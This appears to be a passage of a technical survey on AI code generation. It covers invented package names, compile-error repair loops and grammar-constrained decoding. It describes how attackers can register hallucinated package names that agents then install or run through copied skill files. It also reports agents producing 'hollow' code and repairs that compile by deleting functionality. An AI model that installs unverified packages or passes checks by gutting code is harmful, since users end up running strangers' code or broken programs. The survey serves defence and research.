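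Few of the invented Python names were misspellings. Only 13% were within two single-character edits of a real package, and nearly half were at least six edits away, so a filter that looks for near-copies of popular packages would miss most of them. About 9% were real packages in JavaScript but not in Python. Models presumably invent the rest much as they invent function names, by combining plausible parts into a name nobody has used.

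Because so many invented names recur, unlucky sampling cannot be their main cause. Raising the temperature above 1 produced many more invented packages, but excluding unlikely tokens with top-p and similar methods did not help. Spracklen and colleagues concluded that even greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce invented packages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this on eight small open models and found that about a quarter of the packages recommended under greedy decoding did not exist.

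### The same prompts in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from 2024 to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The first three columns of the table show invented names as a percentage of all package mentions. The last column shows the percentage of responses with at least one invented name.

| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript | Responses |
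|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

The best of these models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier, but an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now performs about as well as the commercial ones. The comparison with the earlier result is approximate because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages.

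Every model invented package names at a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, whereas in 2024 the average rate was higher in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that models have more ways to get Python package names wrong because the names follow less uniform conventions and more often differ from module names. The experiment does not test this explanation.

These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. They replace the rates of 4.62% to 6.10% reported in earlier versions, which relied on package lists from 2025 and so missed packages that appeared after the lists were made but before the experiment. For the new version, Churilov looked up each suspect name in the live registries, using two methods and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time the model wrote the name.

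The effect is easiest to see for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The live lookup removed 51 mentions of packages that already existed when the model named them. A separate correction removed 189 mentions where the model had written a correct import statement and the earlier count had mistaken the module's name for a package name. Another 44 mentions were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and the last 12 were unclear cases or spelling variants.

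Djire and colleagues found a similar problem with Python's standard library, whose modules come with the language and don't appear in any registry. Counting modules such as `os` and `math` as invented would have raised their average rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, down from an earlier figure of 127. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of every model in the experiment, but some are unavailable. Only the Ember project can register four of the npm names, because they begin with its prefix, and PyPI prohibits certain names. PyPI's security team reviewed the earlier list and found that outsiders could register 41 of its Python names.

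The experiment did not cover agents. The models had no tools or retrieved documentation, and a model that can search a registry may do much better. GPT-5.4-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort to save money and gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts. That explains why it has the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per response. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so some models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

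### Rust, a less common ecosystem

Most research on invented packages covers Python and JavaScript. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied Rust, a language for systems software that has much less public code. Rust's packages are called crates. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and extracted 48,494 references to crates from the generated code. By their count, 22% of the references were to crates that do not exist. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus, and neither model size nor temperature made much difference.

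The true rate is probably much lower, because about 45% of the supposedly invented names were real library modules miscounted as missing crates. The most common was `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library. A program with the line `use std::thread;` can correctly call `thread::spawn`. The extraction method takes the word before the double colon as a crate name and looks it up in a list of crates, so it may have counted correct code like this as an error.

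Five of the ten most common names, including `trefcell` and `thashset`, also look like artefacts. They are real Rust types, such as `RefCell` and `HashSet`, in lower case with a `t` in front, which may be left over from a tab character. Such counting errors do not depend on what a model knows, so they would also help to explain why larger models did no better.

Djire and colleagues avoided the problem by asking models to list packages instead of extracting them from code. With ordinary sampling, the eight small models they tested invented 18.5% to 63.1% of the Rust crates they listed, compared with 12.1% to 35.6% of the Python packages. This fits the pattern for cloud functions, where models make more errors on functions they have seen less often. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model invented fewer crates.

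An invented crate in Rust code is also less immediately dangerous than an invented Python package in an install command. Rust's build tool downloads a crate only if the project's configuration file, `Cargo.toml`, lists it. If only the source code refers to the crate, the build fails. The danger comes when a programmer or an agent adds the missing name to `Cargo.toml` to fix the build.

### What happened to the invented names

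The models in Churilov's experiment invented 2,282 different names. By November 2026, a little over six months later, somebody had registered 25 of them. One contained malware, which npm has since removed. Two were empty, and one of those had openly been registered to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names to stop attackers from using them, so a registration does not prove an attack.

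Churilov mistakenly uploaded the list of invented names that all the models shared, and it was public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. With so few names, however, the test could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10%.

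A registration rate of 1% suggests that attackers are not yet registering these names systematically. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because uploading a package is free and Churilov estimates that the model queries for a search of this size cost about $1,160.

The models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had already removed, 13 from npm and 10 from PyPI. *What is Slopsquatting?*, written by Durnas for the security company Aikido, describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`. The real tool is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, and a model may well shorten the name. In early February 2026 the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas says nobody can prove that models' suggestions were the reason the attacker chose the name.

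### How an invented name spreads

A package name that one model invents can reach people who never used that model. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. A tool with that name exists, but it is part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name. According to Durnas, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

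A similar case in January 2026 involved agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen describes finding 237 GitHub repositories with instructions for agents to use an npm package called `react-codeshift`, which had never existed. The name appears to combine the names of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

Durnas traces the name to a single upload of 47 agent skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. A language model had written them, and apparently nobody had tested the commands. Other people copied the files into their own projects, and someone translated them into Japanese. The instructions used `npx`, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step, so an agent that followed them would have run whatever was registered under that name.

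Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` on January 14, before any attacker did, and published an empty package. Downloads began soon after and continued at a couple per day. Durnas attributes them to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, but a download count does not show who or what made the request.

In July 2026, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues) reported that models also invent the names of code repositories and skills when users ask an agent to fetch them. This happened in up to 85% of attempts for repositories and up to 100% for skills. Outsiders can register many of these names too, so a check that covers only package registries misses them.

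### What a registry lookup can and cannot catch

Looking up every package in its registry before installing it reliably catches names that nobody has registered, but it lets through a name that an attacker has registered, because the package exists. Spracklen and colleagues consider this kind of filter ineffective, since an attacker can publish a package as soon as a model starts inventing its name.

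The user cares whether the name belongs to the package the code needs, and a registry lookup is unsound for that condition because it also accepts real packages that have nothing to do with the task. It may also be incomplete. A checker that looks up the names in import statements will reject correct code that imports `cv2` unless it maps that name to `opencv-python`.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to measure how many bad package names a lookup would miss. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and passed failures on to a larger model from the same family. About a third of the requests were designed to provoke invented names. Their detector first looked up each name on PyPI. If the package existed, a classifier judged whether it looked suspicious, mainly from the number of maintainers and whether there was a link to GitHub. About half of the 179 flagged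 names were on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have accepted them.

That share probably overstates the danger. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the roughly 90 flags on existing packages, and `PIL` is the correct module name for the image library Pillow. Several other flagged names, such as `skimage`, are module names of well-known packages. Many of the flagged programs may therefore have been correct, and would become dangerous only if someone mistook the module name for a package name and tried to install it. Raj and Sahu did not check whether the suspicious packages were malicious, and they point out that an attacker could fool the classifier by adding convincing details to a package's page.

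Asking a second model is not a dependable fix either. In the 85 cases where the first model kept failing, the larger Llama model produced a clean answer in only 14. It often failed because it invented the same names. Raj and Sahu expect a model from a different family to do better, but they did not test one.

*PackMonitor* (February 2026) checks package names during decoding, as the model writes them, and is intended to eliminate package hallucinations entirely. If such a system allows only names from a list, it can guarantee that every package was on the list, but whether the packages are safe depends on who compiled the list. A copy of the whole registry would include anything that attackers had registered before the copy was made.

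A shorter list of trusted packages gives better protection than a plain lookup, as Spracklen and colleagues accept, but they call it a blunt method that needs constant updating. It would also reject good packages that are new or obscure. For packages outside such a list, Durnas recommends checking who published them and when, and requiring special permission before an agent installs them. Both measures make it less likely that an invented name leads straight to running a stranger's code, but neither stops the model from inventing names.

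### Making models invent fewer names

Other defences try to reduce the number of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on the models' own earlier answers, after removing every answer that contained an invented package. The share of packages that DeepSeek Coder 6.7B invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama 7B lost only about 3 points on HumanEval but still invented 10.3% of its packages.

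Training of this kind usually uses a registry to check which names are real, so an attacker can interfere with the training. Churilov notes that if someone registers an invented name before the training data is labelled, the name will count as valid and the model will not learn to avoid it. At the current registration rate of about 1%, this would affect few names.

Djire and colleagues compared seven methods that leave the model unchanged. They used eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 tasks in each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. With ordinary sampling, the models invented an average of 29.7% of the packages they recommended.

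Retrieval, which adds descriptions of related packages to the prompt, lowered the average rate to 18.1%. It had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The rate fell most in Ruby and Rust, by more than 23 percentage points each. In JavaScript, though, retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average rose by 12.7 points. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or its settings.

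The tasks may also have favoured retrieval, because a language model wrote them from package descriptions in the same registries that the retrieval system searched. Zheng and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding retrieved crate descriptions to requests for Rust code. The measured rate fell by 1 to 2 points for two models and rose slightly for a third. Much of their count consisted of library modules rather than crates, so better information about crates could not have changed it much.

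Greedy decoding and self-refinement, in which the model reviews and corrects its own answer, both averaged 25.6%. The greedy decoding result warrants some caution because the reported rates for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B are identical to those for ordinary sampling in all four languages, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The effect of greedy decoding on other models varied widely. For Rust, it lowered the smaller Qwen model's rate from 63.1% to 31.7% but raised the smaller DeepSeek model's rate from 49.1% to 70.7%.

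Self-refinement worked less well when the models wrote whole programs. It increased the number of real packages in the code, but also the number of invented ones. Several methods that adjust token probabilities, by comparing the model with a smaller one or with its own earlier layers, did not lower the average rate of invented packages, and one of them, DoLa, raised it to 38.0%.

A low rate of invented packages can also be misleading, because a model that recommends hardly any packages will invent few. Djire and colleagues therefore measured how many recommended packages were both real and relevant to the task. Greedy decoding scored best, ahead of self-refinement.

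The ranking changed when the prompts contained invented names, as they would if a user had copied one from a faulty skill file. With ordinary sampling, 47% to 93% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. Greedy decoding made little difference in most cases, since it adds no information about which packages are real. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate of invented packages in 29 of the 32 combinations. Even with the best method for each combination, that rate ranged from 11% for one model in Python to 87% for another in Ruby.

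## Compile errors in generated code, and what compiler feedback repairs

A malicious package installs normally, so nothing warns the user. Compile errors are easier to deal with, because a compiler rejects the program before it runs and usually reports the line and the reason. A programmer or an automated system can send this report to the model and ask for a corrected program, which fixes many errors. But a compiler checks only the rules of the language, so the corrected program may compile and no longer do what was intended.

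### Which errors are common in which language

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, asked six models to solve 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. The models wrote five programs per problem in each language, without using a compiler. The table shows the percentage of programs that did not compile. It leaves out Python, where the rate was at most 1% because the interpreter checks only syntax before running a program.

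| Model | Java | C | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7 | 10 | 11 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 | 16 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 25 | 26 | 42 |

All six models are small or old by current standards. The smaller ones had the most trouble with Rust, which has stricter rules than the other languages and less public code to learn from. Harder problems also led to more compile errors. Across all five languages, GPT-4.1-mini's compile-error rate rose from 2% on the easiest problems to 10% on the hardest, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 13% to 39%.

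In *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the same researchers added gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the causes of failure in 52,669 programs that did not compile. In a sample also labelled by people, it chose exactly the same causes as they did for 84% to 91% of programs, depending on the language. The next table gives the main causes as percentages of all compile errors in each language. One program can contain several errors.

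| Cause | Java | C | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 8 | 36 | 57 | 21 |
| Incompatible types | 43 | 22 | 20 | 43 |
| Undeclared variable | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Undeclared function | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| No public class | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership or lifetime | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

In a typical missing-import error, GPT-4.1-mini used the C++ integer type `uint32_t` without the line `#include <cstdint>` that defines it. C and C++ programs need such a line for almost everything, even printing. Java and Rust load the most common parts of their standard libraries automatically, so there are fewer imports for a model to omit.

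Type errors made up a high share of Java's errors partly because Java had far fewer errors of other kinds than C or C++. It had about as many type errors as they did, while Rust had more than three times as many. In TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues attributed 94% of compile errors to failed type checks.

Only 3% to 5% of these errors in each language were hallucinations in the narrow sense, meaning uses of a field or method that does not exist, although some of the undeclared functions may also be invented. Contest problems need little beyond the standard library, so the share is probably higher in code that calls large or unfamiliar libraries.

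Forgotten imports also depend on the model and the prompt, and are not an inherent weakness of language models. They accounted for 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's C++ errors, but gpt-oss-120b forgot only one import in the C++ experiment. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the share of missing imports in C++ from 57% to 41%.

### A program that Rust rejects

Rust's ownership rules prevent one part of a program from changing a value while another part still holds a reference to it. The following function, simplified from an example in *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), breaks these rules. It should remove a four-letter header from a message and report whether the header marked the message as urgent.

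```rust
fn format_message(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    let urgent = header == "HIGH";
    format!("urgent: {}, text: {}", urgent, msg)
}
```

The compiler rejects the third line:

```
error[E0502]: cannot borrow `*msg` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable
```

The variable `header` is a reference to the first four letters of `msg`, not a copy of them. The third line deletes those letters, and the fourth line would then read them. In C, similar code could compile and read the wrong memory.

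A good repair changes the second line to `let header = msg[..4].to_string();`, which makes a separate copy. Deleting the third line also makes the code compile, but then the function no longer removes the header. The error message does not distinguish between these repairs, because the compiler has no information about what the function is for.

### One pass of the loop

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tests a simple version of the compile-and-repair loop. It evaluates 16 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 699 tasks in C from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming exercises.

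The model receives the task and an instruction to answer only with C code. A script takes the first marked block of code from the answer, or the whole answer if nothing is marked, and compiles it with gcc. If compilation fails, the script sends the model its program and the error message and asks for a corrected version. The earlier exchange stays in the model's context. The loop ends when a program compiles or after the fifth program.

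The table compares the percentage of tasks with a program that compiled, for six of the models.

| Model | One attempt | Up to five, with gcc's messages |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.0 | 97.4 |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.2 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.3 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The gains ranged from 5.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 1B to 79.4 for Qwen3 4B. Most of the gains came early. With Llama 3.3, 656 programs compiled at the first attempt, 40 at the second and only two after that. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) reports a slower rise in ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, where GPT-5's success rate went from 19% to 53% after two rounds of feedback and to 77% after five.

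The largest gain, Qwen3 4B's, probably came mostly from correcting the format of its answers rather than repairing C. The model changed an average of 338 lines between its first and second answers, compared with 8 for Llama 3.3, and its own two answers had almost no text in common. Its first answers also barely resembled C solutions. Most likely the script mistook other text in them for code, and the error message prompted the model to use the right format.

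Kjellberg and colleagues also counted errors on the tasks where the loop had helped most. Failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Undefined references (calls to functions that the program never defines) fell by 87%, and syntax errors fell by 75%. About two thirds of the undefined references were to a missing `main` function, which every complete C program needs. Answers in the wrong programming language fell by only 44%, perhaps because gcc's messages about Python code don't indicate that it is Python. These reductions would be smaller across all 699 tasks, since the researchers chose the tasks that had improved most.

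The comparison also gave the loop five attempts and the model alone one, so some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the messages. *MOSAIC* (2026) offers better evidence that the messages matter, because it varied only what the model received after a failure. The model wrote C++ components for a processor simulator. Without feedback, 22% of programs compiled. A reminder about the eight functions the model most often left out raised this to 41%, and the full error log raised it to 73%. Adding an instruction to fix the errors without restructuring the program raised it to 88%.

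### Whether repaired programs still do their job

Kjellberg and colleagues concluded that the loop made programs compile without changing their meaning. They tested this by measuring how closely each program resembled a reference solution, not by running the programs. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared pieces of text, and CodeBERTScore, which compares code with a neural network. For most models, adding the compiler hardly changed the scores.

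Similarity to a reference solution is a poor substitute for testing, because a program's behaviour can change while its similarity score barely does. Deleting the third line of the Rust function leaves most of the text intact but removes one of the two things the function does. On *PROBE*, two rounds of feedback raised the share of programs that passed every test by 5 percentage points, while similarity to the reference solutions stayed almost the same.

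For each of three tasks, Kjellberg and colleagues checked by hand one program that each model wrote with the compiler and one it wrote without. Each group had 48 programs. With the compiler, incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18, and correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Qwen3 4B solved all three tasks with the compiler, although its programs had some of the lowest similarity scores in the experiment. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that the loop made programs worse. More often, it turned a program that did not compile into one that was partly correct.

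In *Unreliable in Practice?*, missing-import errors were gone after feedback in 80% of cases, but the final program passed every test in only 12%. For incompatible types, the figures were 66% and 8%. Part of the gap exists because fixing one compile error can leave another. In Rust, feedback lowered the share of programs that did not compile only from about 23% to 15%, averaged over the six models in *PROBE*. Programs for hard problems also fail to compile more often, and many of the programs that fail would have given wrong answers even if they had compiled.

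Better evidence comes from a study of stronger models. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues had seven models translate 20 complex C libraries into Rust, with up to 20 rounds of compiler feedback, and then ran tests. The table shows percentages without and with feedback for five of the models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Compiled | Passed the tests | Passed, out of those that compiled |
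|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 → 93 | 32 → 61 | 66 → 66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 54 → 96 | 36 → 61 | 66 → 63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 → 86 | 24 → 50 | 61 → 59 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34 → 61 | 24 → 40 | 69 → 65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 → 64 | 8 → 30 | 57 → 47 |

The figure in the last column did not change for Opus 4.8 and fell by only 2 to 4 points for the next three models. It would have fallen sharply if these models had often repaired programs by removing the difficult parts. It fell by 10 points for Qwen3.5 9B, so that model's repaired programs were less reliable than those that compiled on the first attempt. The repaired programs may also have been harder to translate, which would explain some of the drop.

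Strong models can still produce code that looks complete but does no work when it runs. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents were asked to build other agents, reports recurring cases of these "hollow runtimes". A compiler does not reject code for this flaw.

### What the loop guarantees

If the loop returns only programs that the compiler has accepted, every program it returns is guaranteed to compile, but only with the same compiler version, settings and libraries. The C++ program without `#include <cstdint>` can compile on one machine and fail on another, because one of its other headers includes `<cstdint>` on some systems but not on others.

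The loop may also end without a program that compiles. After five attempts, Gemma 3 1B still had none for 62% of the tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B failed on only one task. In the ABAP experiment, the open model Codestral-22B did not succeed in any round. Allowing more rounds makes success more likely, but no number of rounds ensures it, because a model can keep repeating the same mistake. If a system returns its last attempt whether or not it compiles, it can't guarantee that the code it returns will compile.

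How much a successful compile guarantees depends on the language. Rust's compiler rules out many kinds of memory error in ordinary code, whereas a C compiler accepts a program that reads past the end of an array. The collection in *Unreliable in Practice?* includes 34,057 programs that compiled but crashed or stopped with an error on at least one test.

### Compiling before the program is finished

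The ordinary feedback loop is slow because the compiler checks the program only after the model has finished a whole file. By then the model may have built a lot of code on an early mistake. In the experiments by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, which also included tasks with recently changed Rust libraries, error reports contained an average of 13.8 separate messages. Feedback added an average of 233 seconds per task, nearly quadrupling the time.

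Their alternative, generative compilation, checks the program while the model is still writing it. A small tool completes the unfinished code with placeholders that fit any type, and the normal Rust compiler checks the result. In the function above, the compiler could report the error soon after the fourth line uses `header`. The model then starts again with the unfinished program and the error message in its prompt. On average, this lowered the share of outputs with compile errors from 20.7% to 13.1% and reduced the added time to 135 seconds.

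The method aims to be complete for unfinished programs. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved completeness for a small model of Rust and argued informally that it holds for the full language. As a result, the method sometimes detects a fatal error late. For example, it has to accept a call to an unknown function until the file ends. The full compiler checks the finished file, so these delays do not weaken the final guarantee.

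### Coding agents that compile as they work

Current coding agents run compilers and tests without being asked, often many times during a task. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 115 real software upgrades in five programming languages, with a median of about 3,700 changed lines. The agents could build and run the code but could not see the final tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted 3,603 failed subtasks into categories, and people agreed with its choices on 88% of a small sample.

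Build errors, which here include Python programs that fail on import, caused 28% of the failures. The share varied greatly between models:

| Model | Subtasks passed (%) | Build errors, as a share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 38 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 17 | 41 |

Build errors caused only about 1% of Opus 4.7's subtasks to fail, compared with about a third of Seed-2.0-Pro's. Most of Opus 4.7's failures were programs that built but behaved wrongly, and most of the rest were missing features. Every agent had access to a compiler, so access does not explain the difference in build errors. Seed-2.0-Pro averaged only 36 tool calls per task, against about 100 for Opus 4.7, so it may often have stopped before checking its work.

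The results from small models therefore apply only partly to stronger ones. Compiler messages help strong models too, with large gains on difficult Rust code. But the failure rates of small models on short exercises are a poor guide to current agents, for which getting code to compile is often the easier part of the job. Even without an agent's tools, wrong behaviour can be more common than failure to compile. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested industrial controller programs written by five models, including GPT-5.5. It found that 8.7% of the programs failed to compile or build, while 12.4% ran but behaved wrongly.

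Build failures also remain common in real projects. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examined changes that coding agents submitted to public projects, where servers automatically build and check each change. Builds succeeded for about 64% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 81% to 83% of those from Devin. These checks can fail for reasons other than compile errors. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), failing builds were the reason for 21 of the rejected bug fixes (6.9%).

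In a large project, one build error can cause many failures. More than half of the build errors that Xu and colleagues recorded resulted from a fault elsewhere in shared code. In one task, GPT-5.4 added features to Falcon, a Python web framework. One file it wrote contained the line `import falcon.routing.converters`. Python ran this line while still loading `falcon`, so the import failed, no test could start, and all five subtasks failed. A relative import, `from . import converters`, would have avoided the problem, and loading the package once would have revealed it.

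## Restricting the model to a grammar

Constrained decoding prevents some of the errors that compiler feedback would otherwise have to repair. Before the model picks a token, the decoder removes any that would make the program invalid. The simplest version checks tokens against the programming language's grammar, which can guarantee that the program parses.

### How the mask works

Let $L$ be the set of programs that fit the grammar. A piece of unfinished code is a valid prefix if some continuation turns it into a program in $L$:

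$$L^p=\{s \mid \text{there is an } s' \text{ such that } ss'\in L\}$$

Mündler and colleagues describe a loop that runs once for each new token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A checker tests whether the code so far, followed by a candidate token, is still a valid prefix. The token that ends the text passes only if the program is already complete.
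3. The decoder sets the probability of each rejected token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1.
4. The decoder draws one of the remaining tokens and appends it to the code.

If $P(t\mid s)$ is the model's own probability for token $t$ after code $s$, an allowed token gets the probability

$$P_{\text{mask}}(t\mid s)=\frac{P(t\mid s)}{\sum_{u\,:\,su\in L^p}P(u\mid s)}$$

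The earlier line `requests.get(url.json()` is missing a closing bracket. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to ending the text here, 0.3 to a closing bracket and 0.1 to a comma. The grammar doesn't allow the text to end while a bracket is open, so the closing bracket's probability rises to 0.75 and the comma's to 0.25. The most likely result, `requests.get(url.json())`, parses but fails when it runs, because `url` is a string and strings have no `json` method.

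Some systems check every token in the vocabulary before drawing one. Mündler and colleagues draw a token first, check only that token, and draw again if it fails. Both methods give the same probabilities, but the second usually needs few checks because most high-probability tokens are valid.

The finished program must parse, by induction. The empty text is a valid prefix. If the code so far is a valid prefix but not yet a complete program, some continuation completes it, and vocabularies contain all common single characters, so at least one token passes the check. Adding any allowed token gives another valid prefix. The decoder can end the text only when the program is complete, so every program it ends this way is in $L$.

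The argument assumes that the model finishes within its token and time limits. Every valid prefix has a valid ending, but nothing forces the model to write one. A grammar allows comments and lists of any length, so a model can continue one until it reaches its limit and leave a fragment that does not parse. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that endless repetition is a general problem for constrained decoding and occurs more often with smaller models.

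The decoder also needs access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that OpenAI's API did not provide them, so outsiders could not apply the method to OpenAI's models.

### Why an ordinary parser is not enough

An ordinary parser checks complete programs, so it reports an error both for `requests.get(url`, which only needs a closing bracket, and for `requests.get(url]`, which no continuation can repair. Constrained decoding needs an incremental parser, which can distinguish these two cases and determine what may come next.

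A model's tokens do not always match the grammar's symbols, which makes the restriction harder to apply. A Python parser reads `ret` as a name, but if the model's next token is `urn`, the two form the keyword `return`. After `def is`, the single token `_prime():` completes the function name `is_prime` and adds two brackets and a colon. A checker that handles such tokens badly can force the model to split its code into tokens at unusual places, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can considerably lower the accuracy of the output.

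*SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) deals with the mismatch by separating the part of the code that later tokens cannot change from the last few characters, which they still can. In `def is`, the keyword `def` is settled, but `is` could become part of a longer word. The parser then lists the kinds of symbol that can follow, here a name and an opening bracket, and the system looks for tokens that fit. Testing about 50,000 tokens from scratch at every step would be slow, so SynCode does most of the work in advance and stores the results in a table. Building the table for Python took six to ten minutes and is done once for each model's vocabulary.

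SynCode looks only one or two grammar symbols ahead, so it can let through a long token whose last characters break the grammar. Guaranteeing that every finished program parses requires looking further ahead than SynCode does in practice. SynCode never removes a token that the grammar allows, a property that Ugare and colleagues call soundness and Biagiola and colleagues would call completeness.

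Older neural code generators avoided the mismatch by building a program's syntax tree directly. At each step they chose a grammar rule instead of a piece of text, so the result always had a valid structure. But these generators needed specially designed networks, while a mask works with an ordinary language model.

### From SynCode to current engines

Ugare and colleagues tested SynCode on three models that were small or old for 2024. Each model wrote 20 programs for every HumanEval problem, in Python and in Go, a language less common in training data. The table shows the number of programs with syntax errors and the percentage that passed all tests, first without the grammar and then with it.

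| Model | Python: syntax errors | Python: passed (%) | Go: syntax errors | Go: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 271 → 15 | 6.8 → 6.9 | 573 → 49 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| WizardCoder-1B | 36 → 3 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 1,031 → 50 | 9.3 → 9.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 291 → 2 | 11.2 → 11.5 | 725 → 10 | 3.8 → 4.3 |

Across all experiments in the two languages, SynCode removed 96% of syntax errors on average. Every remaining error came from a program that reached the token limit, as expected from the condition in the inductive argument.

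About a third of WizardCoder's Go programs had syntax errors. The grammar removed nearly all of these errors, but the share of programs that passed rose by only 0.2 percentage points, so most of the programs it made syntactically valid must have been wrong in other ways.

Grammars helped much more with data formats. When Ugare and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for JSON, 98 of its 100 answers were invalid, mostly because it added ordinary sentences before or after the data. With the grammar, all 100 were valid JSON, and the share with the requested fields and types rose from 2% to 66%. Telling the model to write only JSON, without using a grammar, lowered the number of invalid answers to 41.

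Later engines made the checks much faster. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tracks unfinished parts of the output, such as open brackets, on a stack. For most tokens, the top item on the stack is enough to determine whether the token is valid, so the engine can compute the answer in advance. The exceptions are tokens that finish the current part and continue into whatever surrounds it. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens, there were at most 1,134 exceptions, which a further filter reduced to 120. The engine checks these while the graphics processor runs the model, so the grammar adds almost no time.

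*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) adapts the engine to agents, which mix ordinary text with tool calls. The engine does not restrict the text until the agent writes a marker that opens a call, such as one to `get_weather`. It then enforces the format of that tool's arguments until the call is complete. One request may offer hundreds of tools, so the engine reuses its work on the parts that their grammars share.

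SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, include XGrammar-2. Li and colleagues compared it with the Guidance project's llguidance, another open-source engine.

### How masking distorts probabilities

At each step, masking preserves the ratios between the allowed tokens. Over a whole program, it can still change the probabilities drastically.

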